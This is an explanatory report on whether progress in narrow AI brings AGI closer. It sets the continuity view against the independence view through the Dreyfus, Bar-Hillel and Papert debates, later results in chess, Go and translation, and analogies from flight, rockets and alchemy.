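# Does progress in narrow AI bring strong AI closer?

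## What are narrow AI and strong AI, and what would "closer" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things that people need intelligence to do, such as playing chess or translating a letter. Its researchers have had two goals from the start. Narrow AI aims at systems that excel at specific tasks, and general AI aims at systems with the flexibility of human intelligence, according to a panel of researchers in AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, part of a 2021 report from a long-running Stanford study. Since the 1990s, machines have beaten people at one specific task after another. Companies and journalists have often greeted the latest success as a step toward general AI, but whether such successes are steps toward it is in dispute.

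A narrow AI system (some writers say "weak AI") is built or trained for a single task or a small family of tasks. A standard example is DeepMind's AlphaGo, which in 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, in four games out of five. AlphaGo could only play Go. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, says a practical sign of narrowness is that a person usually has to reprogram or reconfigure the system after a small change in its task or setting to restore its performance. Narrow systems can be extremely good at their tasks, as a pocket calculator is at arithmetic, where it outperforms everyone.

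Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can learn and do the range of intellectual tasks that people can. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind and is one of Burnell's co-authors, came up with it independently in 2001 as the title for a book Goertzel was editing. The people who adopted the name meant it partly as a complaint. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that they thought their colleagues had lost sight of the field's original aim by working on single-task programs such as Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the time, took the name as a slight on everyone else's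 work. She points out that many of the narrow projects, including game-playing, later helped the field advance.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed it had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether the model met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Goertzel tried the model and disagreed. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that it only did things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Brockman has no equivalent of AlphaGo's match score to support his claim, because people who agree about what Astra can do may still disagree about what AGI requires.

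Much of that disagreement comes from the definitions. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by whether a system must already be able to *do* the tasks or only to *learn* them, and by how wide the range of tasks is. OpenAI's charter uses a "do" definition: systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The researcher François Chollet instead measures how efficiently a system picks up new skills. If AGI means being able to do a set of tasks, narrow progress is progress toward AGI almost by definition, because each task a machine masters leaves fewer to go. But if AGI means an ability to learn, a machine could master a thousand tasks without improving that ability.

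Even a numerical definition of AGI leaves room for disagreement about how close AI has come to it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten abilities drawn from human intelligence testing, each worth ten percentage points, so 100 percent means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent, but both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. People who go by the total will say that AGI came much closer in those two years, but someone who thinks AGI is impossible without lasting memory may say that there was no progress on the main obstacle.

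Goldfeder and colleagues also object to the word "general". They argue that people are specialists in the tasks they evolved to do. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest human chess player, is poor at chess compared with ordinary chess software. Goertzel accepts that no real system, human or artificial, has unlimited generality. The objection is fair, but it doesn't undermine a definition that requires only the human range of abilities.

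### Two senses of "strong AI"

The phrase "strong AI" began as a term about minds. The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, used "weak AI" for the claim that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, and "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and has other mental states. He argued against the strong claim with a thought experiment. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols with others. To readers outside, the answers look like those of a native speaker, but the person in the room understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. He still held that some machines can think, because he counted brains as machines, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*.

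The later sense concerns breadth of ability and does not require consciousness. In a 2005 essay, the inventor Ray Kurzweil called AI "narrow" when it equals or exceeds people at specific tasks and "strong" when it has the full range of human intelligence (quoted in Treder, 2005, *Advanced Human Intelligence*).

The work Searle criticized shows how much the two senses differ. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written a program that answered questions about simple stories. Given a story in which a customer receives a burned hamburger and storms out without paying, such a program could answer that the customer did not eat it. The program was narrow by any measure of breadth, but some of its admirers held that it literally understood the stories, which is a claim of strong AI in Searle's sense. From here on, this report discusses only breadth of ability, which it calls "AGI". Goldfeder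 and colleagues also set Searle's question aside, arguing that it gives engineers no test that a machine could fail.

### How current systems learn

Most systems in the present debate are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, and passes a result to the next layer. *Training* means setting those weights. The network produces an output for an example, a formula measures the error, and a procedure called gradient descent shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Engineers repeat this over millions or billions of examples. The procedure is much the same for photographs, speech and board positions, so the method is general even when each resulting network does only one job.

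*Reinforcement learning* is training without correct answers to copy. The system acts, often in a simulation, and receives a reward signal. Training then makes the actions that led to reward more likely. AlphaGo's reward depended on whether it won or lost the game. Its makers combined this with training on games between people and a search through possible continuations. The AI100 panel distinguished the general method from the narrow Go player it produced, and later arguments depend on this distinction.

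In *pretraining on text*, a neural network receives part of a passage and predicts the next word, and its weights are then corrected using the word that actually came next. Because the text already contains the correct answer, nobody needs to label it, and developers can use a large share of the internet. A *large language model*, such as one of the GPT models, is a very big neural network trained this way. Developers usually then adapt it with a smaller amount of further training ("fine-tuning") and with reinforcement learning.

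*Transfer* is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. For example, a model might get better at logic puzzles after training on computer code. Training on new tasks can also erase skills a network already had, a problem researchers have worked on for decades.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems with one another and with people. High scores can mislead. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, describes how language programs of that time outscored people on tests with names like "reading comprehension", in many cases because statistical patterns in the questions gave the answers away. The programs lacked the broader skills the tests were named after. Burnell and colleagues therefore ask for tests with unpublished questions in varied formats, and for outside auditors to check both the tests and the results.

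### Three meanings of "closer"

Someone who says that a narrow success brings AGI closer may mean that the success is *evidence*, so a well-informed person who hears of it should expect AGI sooner than before. Whether they should depends on what they already believed, and a success that everyone expected should not change anyone's forecast.

The speaker may instead mean that the work supplies *parts or methods*, such as a training procedure or a piece of software, that will end up in AGI or in the systems from which people develop it. This is a claim about engineering, and it could be true of a project that nobody noticed at the time.

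Narrow AI can also provide *indirect help*. A narrow success may attract investors, pay for computer chips or give researchers better tools, even though no part of the system itself ends up in AGI.

Narrow AI can bring AGI closer in one sense but not in others. Suppose a company earns a fortune from software that routes phone calls, one of Kurzweil's examples of narrow AI, and spends the money on AGI research. AGI may well arrive earlier as a result, but it will contain none of the routing code, and nobody will have learned from the software how hard general intelligence is. A forecaster therefore has a reason to bring the date forward after hearing about the research budget, but not after hearing only that the software works.

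People in this debate often defend one of these claims with arguments for another. Bryson's remark that game-playing programs later helped the field is about parts and methods. It may be true, but it doesn't settle whether people who saw Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 should have expected AGI sooner.

### The continuity view and the independence view

The *continuity view* is that advances in narrow AI are, at least in part, advances toward AGI. Its defenders need to claim only that work on narrow problems keeps producing general methods, and that some narrow tasks are impossible to do well without broad competence. They can accept that most narrow programs contribute almost nothing. Critics often attack a cruder version on which every improvement counts, however trivial, which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy.

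Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, makes the second claim about language. He told Musser that predicting the next word is as specific a training task as winning at chess, but that a system that does it well has to acquire grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. He thinks the first large language models were already general, though barely articulate. If he is right, engineers have already built general systems by working intensively on one narrow task.

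On the *independence view*, narrow AI and AGI are different problems, and progress on the first is no evidence of progress on the second. Recent defenders include the physicist David Deutsch and the computer scientist Erik Larson. The view does not imply that AGI is impossible or that narrow AI is useless. Its most plausible version is roughly that a general intelligence, unlike a narrow one, can cope with tasks nobody prepared it for. Engineers working on a narrow problem try to avoid that requirement by fixing the rules of the task or supplying an enormous number of examples, so they succeed at the same rate whether the general problem is nearly solved or untouched. Mitchell comes close to this view when she lists, as the first of four fallacies in AI, the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence.

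Large language models are a difficult case for the independence view because they can do many things they weren't individually trained to do. Its defenders can reply, as Goertzel did in 2023, that breadth is not the same as the ability to learn. He wrote that the models of the time were still narrow, or "closed-scope", and only looked general because their scope included much of what people had put on the internet. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser in 2026 that a truly intelligent system would be far more compact, would have read far less than a person and would learn better. The two sides can therefore agree on every benchmark score and still disagree about whether covering most known tasks brings a system closer to handling unknown ones.

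Many researchers hold views between these two. Goertzel has proposed a "core AGI hypothesis", that building broad intelligence is "at bottom qualitatively different" from building narrower kinds. This is weaker than independence, because two problems can differ in kind and still share parts. He doubts that step-by-step improvement of language models will produce human-level AGI, but finds it plausible that they could be a significant component of such a system. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, was harsher, and in 2023 called large language models an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI.

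Anyone forecasting when AGI will arrive has to choose between the continuity view and the independence view. Mitchell cites surveys from 2016 and 2018 in which the median AI researcher gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2060. On the continuity view, one can reach such a date by projecting the rate at which machines have mastered tasks onto the tasks that remain. On the independence view, that projection is worthless because AGI requires a discovery whose timing the trend does not predict. The date is then more uncertain but not necessarily later, since somebody might make the discovery next year.

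A hypothetical example shows how quickly the two views diverge. Suppose two forecasters both put the chance of AGI within ten years at 20 percent, and a program then masters some hard task. The first forecaster holds the continuity view and thinks such a success is twice as probable if AGI is near as if it is far off. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, raises that forecaster's estimate to 33 percent. The second holds the independence view, thinks the success is equally probable either way, and stays at 20 percent. After four such successes, if each counts as fresh evidence, the first forecaster is at 80 percent and the second is still at 20. A third forecaster with a view in between, who thinks each success is 1.2 times as probable if AGI is near, would be at about 34 percent.

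## Why did early critics deny that narrow successes were first steps?

In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman published *Computers and Thought*, an anthology of early AI research that opens by stating the continuity view. They adopted the computing researcher Paul Armer's idea of a continuum of intelligence, with the programs of the time near the bottom and people much higher. They wrote that the important thing was to keep moving toward the human milestone, and that nobody had produced any evidence, argument or proof of "an insurmountable hurdle along the continuum". Armer was more cautious, allowing that there might be a point on the continuum that machines could never pass, but he saw no sign that it was close to the machines of the day.

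Feigenbaum and Feldman defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". If every program and every person has a place on the same scale, any better program counts as progress. Their anthology includes a program that answered questions about baseball in a very small vocabulary, and describes it as an important initial step toward explaining how people comprehend language.

### Dreyfus's four areas

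In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), written for RAND, a research institute in California, the MIT philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that there is a single scale. He saw quick success followed by unexpected trouble in game playing, problem solving and translation. Arthur Samuel's checkers program beat a former Connecticut champion. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but in 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat the chess program he had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw in 35 moves. Another program by the same three proved 38 of 52 theorems from a classic work of logic. Its more ambitious successor, the General Problem Solver, solved puzzles about ferrying cannibals and missionaries across a river, but Newell then reported that most of the problems of organizing such programs were still unsolved. Five government agencies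 spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years, but no program could reliably use context to pick the right word.

Dreyfus thought that people avoid the difficulties that stopped these programs. He quoted a chess player thinking aloud, who first notices that a rook is undefended and only then works through moves and replies. Newell, Shaw and Simon had themselves estimated that a player considers fewer than 100 positions before a move, and Dreyfus did not believe that anyone could find the rook within that limit by checking the pieces one by one. He concluded that players remain aware of the rest of the board at the edge of their attention, and that this awareness, which he called "fringe consciousness", makes some areas look promising or dangerous. He named two more human abilities that programs lacked: telling the essential features of a problem from the accidental ones, and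 tolerating ambiguity, which means making an idea only as precise as the situation requires.

His example of ambiguity was the word "danger" in chess, which a programmer has to define in advance. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead, who is attacking and whether a forced checkmate is possible, but answering some of those questions requires already knowing which pieces are in danger. A complete definition is therefore circular, and a machine given a cruder one plays badly. Human players avoid this problem because they never have to spell out the whole context.

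Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activity into four areas by how much each relies on these abilities.

| Area | What is distinctive about it | Examples | What he expected of digital computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associative | Meaning and context don't matter | Memorizing nonsense syllables; word-by-word translation with a mechanical dictionary | Success |
| Non-formal | Meaning and context matter, and nobody has made them explicit | Riddles; translating a natural language; recognizing varied and distorted patterns; everyday activity | No success at all |
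| Simple formal | Exact rules, and few enough possibilities to calculate | Tic-tac-toe; checkers; proofs in branches of mathematics where a fixed procedure settles every question; reading a typed page | Success |
| Complex formal | Exact rules, but too many possibilities to calculate | Chess; Go; proofs in branches of mathematics where no such procedure exists; finding complex patterns in noise | A little success |

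On this account, AI's early successes all came from tasks that need none of the three human abilities. A program can play perfect tic-tac-toe because the rules already contain every relevant fact. Its success shows that tic-tac-toe requires no sense of relevance, and doesn't help anyone build a machine that has one.

The boundary between checkers and chess was harder to defend, because both games have exact rules. Dreyfus admitted that they are the same kind of problem in principle, but argued that in practice the number of possible continuations in chess grows too fast for a machine to examine enough of them. Programmers therefore borrow shortcuts from human players, such as judging a position by its dangers, but he said these work only for someone who can already handle context. He thought a difference of degree had become a difference of kind, that the limit of what computers could do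 was "near", and that continued optimism bordered on self-delusion. He compared the optimists to alchemists and to a man who climbs a tree to reach the moon.

He left open the possibility that a machine could be intelligent. Because the brain processes information, he thought machines entirely different from the digital computer might one day do what the brain does. Until then, he recommended that people and computers work together. For example, a chess player who could spot where to look and then ask a computer to calculate the variations would be a formidable opponent.

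### Bar-Hillel and the "first-step fallacy"

The name of the error Dreyfus described comes from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of the first people to work full-time on machine translation. His earliest known wording dates from a 1958 conference in Teddington, England. John McCarthy, in *Programs with Common Sense*, had proposed programs that could do simple verbal reasoning that almost anyone can do. Bar-Hillel objected that the gap between the proposal and a working program was enormous, and doubted that even the first step across it had been taken. A forum post, *A historical anecdote from 1958, because I like history of computing*, recounts the fierce debate that followed. At the end, Bar-Hillel said he did not believe there could be a program that would take any problem and divide all the facts in the universe into the relevant and the irrelevant.

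Two years later he applied the idea to his own field. In a survey that Dreyfus quotes, he recalled that the first translation researchers had quickly solved many problems and felt that they would soon have a working system. But they had solved the simplest problems, and the "few" left over were "very hard indeed". By 1966 he had generalized the point, and he told a meeting of AI researchers that the step from not being able to do something at all to doing it a little is much smaller than the next step, to doing it well.

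Bar-Hillel considered background knowledge the hardest problem. Nirenburg (1996) retells his best-known example in *Bar Hillel and Machine Translation*, a short story in which a boy finds his toy box "in the pen". A human translator knows that the pen must be a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. When colleagues suggested giving the machine this knowledge, Bar-Hillel replied that it would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". He concluded that machine translation would never approach the quality of qualified human translators, even for scientific texts.

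In *Four Lectures on Algebraic Linguistics and Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1962) also dismissed translation by learning machines as "still-born". He noted that the programmer of Samuel's checkers program had supplied all the rules of the game and a good set of strategies, and that training only changed how the program ranked those strategies. He thought it would be "disastrous" to extrapolate from this, or from simple pattern-recognizing networks called perceptrons, to something like translation. Children do learn grammar from a few hundred thousand utterances, but he attributed that to a brain that evolution had specially structured for language.

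Bar-Hillel thought researchers had mistaken an easy first step for a large part of the journey. Dreyfus found this too generous because it concedes that they were going in the right direction. In a 2012 definition quoted by Mitchell, he describes the fallacy as the belief that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" toward AI ever since their first programs. This belief is close to what Feigenbaum and Feldman had written in 1963, but Dreyfus presents it as a mistake.

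Mitchell made it the first of her four fallacies in 2021 and gave more recent examples. Commentators had hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM had called its Watson system a first step into a new era of computing, and the language model GPT-3 had been described as a "step toward general intelligence". She agrees with Dreyfus that common sense is the obstacle people keep failing to foresee. But Deep Blue could only play chess, while GPT-3 was an ancestor of models that now do thousands of things, and we can't tell which system was a step toward anything by calling both descriptions fallacious.

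### Papert's reply

The most detailed early answer to Dreyfus came from Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher also at MIT. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) is angry and often unkind, but it separates three claims that Dreyfus had treated as one: that computers have limits somewhere, that AI research had stagnated, and that the limits lay just beyond what programs could already do. Papert granted that computers have limits, since there are problems that neither computers nor people can solve, but knowing this doesn't help a researcher without some indication of where the limits are.

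Papert rejected the charge of stagnation. Dreyfus had relied on an anthology of early papers, and treated a chess program's 1960 defeat by a child as the latest news in computer chess. Papert thought the early chess programs had played so few games that they were almost certainly full of programming errors. He also arranged for Dreyfus to play a newer program, written at MIT by Richard Greenblatt, and it beat Dreyfus soundly. A newsletter printed the game under a line from Dreyfus's paper saying that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction.

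Papert thought this defense left Dreyfus in a dilemma. If Greenblatt's program was a significant development, then Dreyfus's way of locating the boundary had failed its first test. If the program wasn't significant because it wasn't a world champion, then the boundary lay above the level at which most people play, and an AI researcher could gladly accept it.

Dreyfus had written that a checkers program could explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves, but that chess was different. In his reply, Papert pointed out that this is impossible in checkers too. Suppose a player has only five legal moves in each position, fewer than the average of about seven. Twenty moves ahead there are 5²⁰ sequences, or about 95 trillion, and a computer that examined a million of them every second would need three years to choose one move. Chess has about 30 legal moves per position, so looking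 six moves ahead gives 729 million sequences, compared with about 118,000 in checkers. But that is a difference in quantity, and a bigger computer or a better way of discarding bad moves can make up for it. Dreyfus had judged all possible digital computers by what Papert called the "puny" machines of the first decade, without asking what one with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

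Despite their tone, the two men agreed that a program which does one thing well is not intelligent in the way a person is. Papert thought that intelligence grows out of a large body of knowledge and the operations a system can perform on it. An intelligent system would therefore have to be big, and nobody should expect small experiments by one programmer to show much intelligence. This explains why the early failures proved so little, but it also means that the early successes were a long way from general intelligence, as Bar-Hillel had warned.

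### How the predictions fared

Computers can now do all the main tasks that Dreyfus said were beyond them. Chess was the first, and the way they succeeded at it most damages his argument. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 largely by using special-purpose chips to examine enormous numbers of positions, and it needed nothing like fringe consciousness. Nirenburg had noted a year earlier that the best chess programs contained rather little knowledge of strategy but still consistently beat those modeled on human thinking. Papert was right that capacity alone could get a program past the supposed boundary.

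In Go, which has far more possible continuations than chess, decades of search with hand-written rules produced only weak programs. AlphaGo still searched, but it used neural networks to judge positions and to suggest promising moves, without anyone having defined "promising" for it. Dreyfus was right that a strong player needs some way to pick out the moves worth considering, but he was mistaken in thinking that a digital computer could not do this.

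Translation and the recognition of varied patterns are in his non-formal area, where he expected no success. By 2021 even Mitchell, a critic of AI optimism, listed translation between hundreds of languages among the tasks that had proved relatively easy for machines, and credited deep neural networks (those with many layers) with the advances in image and speech recognition. Language models in 2026 usually choose the right sense of an ambiguous word, although Bar-Hillel's toy box example is no longer a fair test because it appears in so much of the text they train on. In the major languages, their translations of ordinary and technical prose are often close to professional work. Bar-Hillel's "never" was wrong, and developers have roughly approximated the universal encyclopedia he thought absurd by training models on much of the internet.

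AI systems also now prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for generations. Dreyfus inferred that computers would make little progress in some branches of mathematics without human intuition, because no procedure can settle every question in those branches. But to be a good mathematician, a machine, like a person, only has to find proofs of particular statements, not settle every question.

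Dreyfus's non-formal area was wider than this list, since it included all everyday activity. Anyone who concludes from translation and image recognition that machines can handle the whole area is making the kind of extrapolation he and Bar-Hillel objected to. But the record does refute his claim that digital computers could do nothing in that area.

### Are neural networks the "different sort" of machine?

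A defender of Dreyfus can answer that he was right about the programs he criticized. He said that further progress required a new kind of machine, and neural networks may be that kind of machine.

The defense fails if taken literally. Dreyfus wrote that machines able to do the non-formal tasks "could not be digital computers", but today's neural networks run on digital chips, as very long series of exact arithmetical operations. He also thought it improbable that discrete operations could approximate intelligent human behavior, but they do in translation and recognition.

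Dreyfus's argument does better as a claim about programming. He borrowed his description of the machine he had in mind from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had wondered about a computer whose parts had no simple, easily described functions and which worked naturally with patterns and "vague similarities". That is a fair description of a trained neural network. No programmer writes its definition of danger or its list of relevant facts. In a later essay, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, distinguished researchers who used computers to manipulate symbols from a rival school that used them to model the brain and relied on learning and statistics. If the 1965 paper was aimed at the symbol manipulators, it has held up well. Mitchell recounts how the "expert systems" of the 1980s, which applied rules that human specialists had written down, failed in unfamiliar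 situations because the specialists depended on knowledge they couldn't put into words.

Neural networks already existed, however, which weakens this defense. Frank Rosenblatt had demonstrated the perceptron in 1958, and Mitchell calls it a rudimentary precursor of today's deep networks. Bar-Hillel considered it in 1962 and saw no promise in it for translation. In 1972 Dreyfus went further and cited the enthusiasm for perceptrons as a perfect illustration of the first-step fallacy. The enthusiasm was excessive. After the 1958 demonstration, the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected the machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. But the perceptron turned out to be an early step toward the systems that now translate and recognize images, so it would have been a mistake to dismiss it by treating the fallacy as a rule against all limited successes.

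### What is left of the argument

The critics were still right that a limited success does not guarantee that the same path leads to the final goal. Feigenbaum and Feldman were wrong to take comfort from the lack of proof that there was an obstacle. Computers' later success at chess doesn't justify that inference, because a bad inference can have a true conclusion.

Dreyfus's stronger claim, that there was no progress toward general intelligence at all, needs evidence of its own. In 1965 his evidence was that several lines of research had stalled. But neither a stall nor an early success shows whether further progress is possible, and the programs in question were small experiments on slow machines. He still held this claim in 2012, when he wrote that there was no reason to think researchers were making progress toward AI, or even that AI was possible.

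A forecaster can accept the logical point and still think that narrow successes are steps toward AGI. Someone who thinks a certain success is twice as probable if AGI is near treats it as evidence, not as a guarantee. To show that it isn't evidence, a critic has to explain why the success would have been just as likely without progress on the general problem. Dreyfus could explain this for tic-tac-toe and checkers, which he said require none of the abilities that make people intelligent. He could not say the same of translation, because he had argued that nobody can translate well without those abilities. A critic who now says that machines translate well without them may be right, but rejects Dreyfus's account of what translation requires.

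## What do analogies with other technologies show?

Many who deny that narrow successes are steps toward AGI draw an analogy to another technology that people improved for years but that never became what they wanted. Defenders of the continuity view draw analogies to technologies where small steps did add up.

### Analogies for independence

Feigenbaum and Feldman defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first person to climb a tree could claim progress toward a flight to the Moon. He meant that the climber would run out of tree, as well as that the Moon is far away. By contrast, an object approaching the speed of light gets harder and harder to accelerate, but there is no break in the scale of speeds. Dreyfus thought AI was in the climber's position because he held that intelligent activity falls into separate areas.

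Dreyfus used the alchemists to explain how such a mistake can last. They distilled mercury from what looked like dirt, then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold. In a footnote, he rewrote Feigenbaum and Feldman's exhortation as a fifteenth-century alchemist might have put it, including the remark that nobody had proved there was an insurmountable hurdle. He argued that people can always justify continuing research that had an early success.

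The roboticist Rodney Brooks developed the Moon comparison in more detail in *An Analogy For The State Of AI* (2020). He likened AI research since 1956 to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep neural networks to the engine that made powered flight possible. He expected deep networks to transform the economy, as airplanes did. But he compared human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which requires rockets, and rockets rest on different principles and equations. He added that chemical rockets might never reach orbit from a much larger planet, and that nobody knows whether AGI is that kind of problem.

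For Deutsch, the missing ingredient is understanding. Deutsch (2012), in *Creative blocks*, wrote that anyone who hopes to build an AGI before understanding it might as well expect skyscrapers to take off once they are tall enough. An abridged version of the essay from the Oxford Martin School (2012) omits the skyscrapers but makes the same claim, that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades because an AGI differs in kind from every other program. (Deutsch thinks the difference is creativity.)

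In a July 2020 column, the science fiction writer Cory Doctorow wrote that he could no more see a path from improvements in machine learning to general AI than from improvements in horse breeding to an internal combustion engine. *Past Performance is Not Indicative of Future Results* (Doctorow, 2020) then added a comparison with blacksmithing. People understood pistons and the expansion of gases long before there were engines, but a smith hammering metal could not make parts that fit closely enough. The best smith might produce a halting, unreliable engine by throwing away most of the parts. To make a reliable one, people had to give up hammering for casting and machining. Doctorow concedes more in this second comparison, because a smith might at least produce an engine of some kind.

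John McCarthy's analogy with fruit flies supports a narrower claim, that research aimed at winning competitions mainly produces better competitors and only some science. In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the "Drosophila" of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study. Ensmenger, in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, explains the idea as using something simple and familiar to learn about more complex systems. In *AI as Sport*, published a month after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, McCarthy complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding flies for races. There would have been some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

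McCarthy complained that programmers had dropped general techniques because they didn't help win tournaments. Human players divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and analyze each part before considering how they interact. Chess programs analyzed the whole board at once and made up for the inefficiency with computing power. McCarthy imagined chess on a board 32 squares wide, where he expected people to play almost as well as usual and the programs to fail. He blamed the way people had used chess, and proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation so that chess could become a Drosophila for AI again. A supporter of the continuity view can accept all of this. The chess programmer Anthony Cozzie, quoted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*, rejected the premise that human players compute less than programs. He thought the brain uses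 far more computation to match a position against hundreds of thousands of remembered ones than a program uses to search.

### Analogies for continuity

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, drew the opposite lesson from the history of flight in a 2021 essay, *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*. People who think AGI is far off often point out that the brain is complicated, efficient and poorly understood. Kokotajlo replied that the same was true of birds when the first airplanes flew. Evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient designs even where simple, wasteful ones would work. Airplanes had needed an engine with enough power for its weight, and he suggested that computing power might play that role for AI.

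In a 2021 Astral Codex Ten post, *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that human brains are remarkably similar to rat brains, "only much bigger". Enlarging a basic working brain therefore seems to produce human intelligence, and he thought AI learning algorithms might improve in the same way. But he acknowledged that human motivation and attention might depend on built-in structures, and that AI might need a real change of approach to match them.

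A reader commenting on Brooks's post suggested a comparison with organic chemistry. People once believed that making the molecules of living things required a vital force, but chemists then made increasingly complicated ones. The reader expected many useful and interesting systems, including "fragments of minds", between present AI and human-level AI, whereas there is only empty space between the Earth and the Moon. The reader admitted that useful intermediate products might also encourage people to keep building longer ladders to the Moon.

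### Three questions to ask of an analogy

Three questions help to show how much of each analogy carries over to AI:

- Do we know how the goal works, independently of the analogy?
- Is there a measure of the remaining distance?
- Did the earlier technology in fact supply parts, tools or knowledge to the later one?

Airplanes and rockets are the best analogy for the view that progress in narrow AI doesn't bring strong AI closer, because airplanes physically can't reach the Moon. Wings need air to push against, and a jet engine needs oxygen from the air to burn its fuel. In 1977 the Soviet pilot Alexander Fedotov flew a jet to 37,650 meters, still the record for an aircraft taking off under its own jet power. That is about one ten-thousandth of the way to the Moon, and there is almost no air above that height.

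Rocket engineers can also calculate how far they have to go. In 1903, the year the Wright brothers first flew, the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the rocket equation:

Δv = vₑ ln(m₀/m₁)

Δv is the speed the rocket gains, vₑ is the speed of its exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are its mass before and after the burn. Low Earth orbit requires about 7.9 kilometers per second. With a good hydrogen engine, whose exhaust leaves at about 4.4 kilometers per second, the rocket has to start out six times as heavy as it ends up, ignoring air resistance. On a planet of the same density but twice the diameter, the orbital speed doubles and the ratio rises to 36. At four times the diameter, Brooks's other example, it is about 1,300. A few doublings of the planet's diameter would therefore turn a difficult project into a hopeless one. Brooks is right that nobody could have settled this 200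 years ago, and nobody has an equation like Tsiolkovsky's for AGI.

Airplanes nevertheless contributed a great deal to the Moon landings. Rockets didn't develop from airplanes, since Chinese soldiers were using gunpowder rockets by the thirteenth century. But the United States formed NASA in 1958 around an aeronautics agency that had studied airplanes since 1915. Aircraft manufacturers built the stages of the Moon rocket (Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas) and the lander (Grumman). The first American astronauts were military test pilots. Brooks himself says the two technologies are "not completely disjoint". In the terms of this report, airplanes brought the Moon landings closer by supplying methods and indirect help, although a new airplane altitude record was no reason to expect a landing sooner.

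Alchemy was a worse route to gold than Dreyfus's analogy might suggest. The "dirt" from which alchemists extracted mercury was often cinnabar, a compound of mercury and sulfur. Heating it releases the mercury already in it, so this early success did not involve changing one element into another. A lead atom has only three more protons than a gold atom (82 versus 79), but no furnace can remove them, because chemical reactions leave the nucleus unchanged. Physicists at Harvard made radioactive gold in 1941 by bombarding mercury with neutrons. In 2025, physicists on the ALICE experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reported that collisions between beams of lead nuclei had produced about 29 trillionths of a gram of gold in four years.

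Dreyfus wrote that people got gold from lead only after they "abandoned work on the alchemic level". He was right about the theory, and the alchemists' work with mercury proved nothing about gold. But their practical work was useful to their successors. Early chemists took over their methods of distillation and their strong acids. Hennig Brand discovered phosphorus in 1669 while looking for the philosopher's stone in urine. More than two centuries later, Marie and Pierre Curie used chemical separation to find radium, whose radiation then helped physicists study the nucleus.

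The same questions give mixed answers for the other analogies.

| Analogy | Do we know how the goal works? | Is there a measure of distance? | Did the earlier thing contribute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree and Moon | Yes | Yes; the tallest trees cover less than a millionth of the way | Hardly at all |
| Skyscrapers and flight | Yes | Yes, lift compared with weight | A little |
| Horse breeding and engines | Yes | Yes, such as how closely the parts fit | Not to the engine, but early cars borrowed from horse-drawn carriages |
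| Racing flies and genetics | Largely | No single one; a fly's speed is certainly not it | Some, by McCarthy's account |
| Birds and airplanes | Only partly in 1903 | Power for weight, but it misleads | Yes |
| Rat and human brains | No | Neuron counts, but they mislead | Yes, through shared ancestors |
| Organic molecules | Yes, once chemists know the structure | Roughly, the atoms and bonds still to put in place | Yes |

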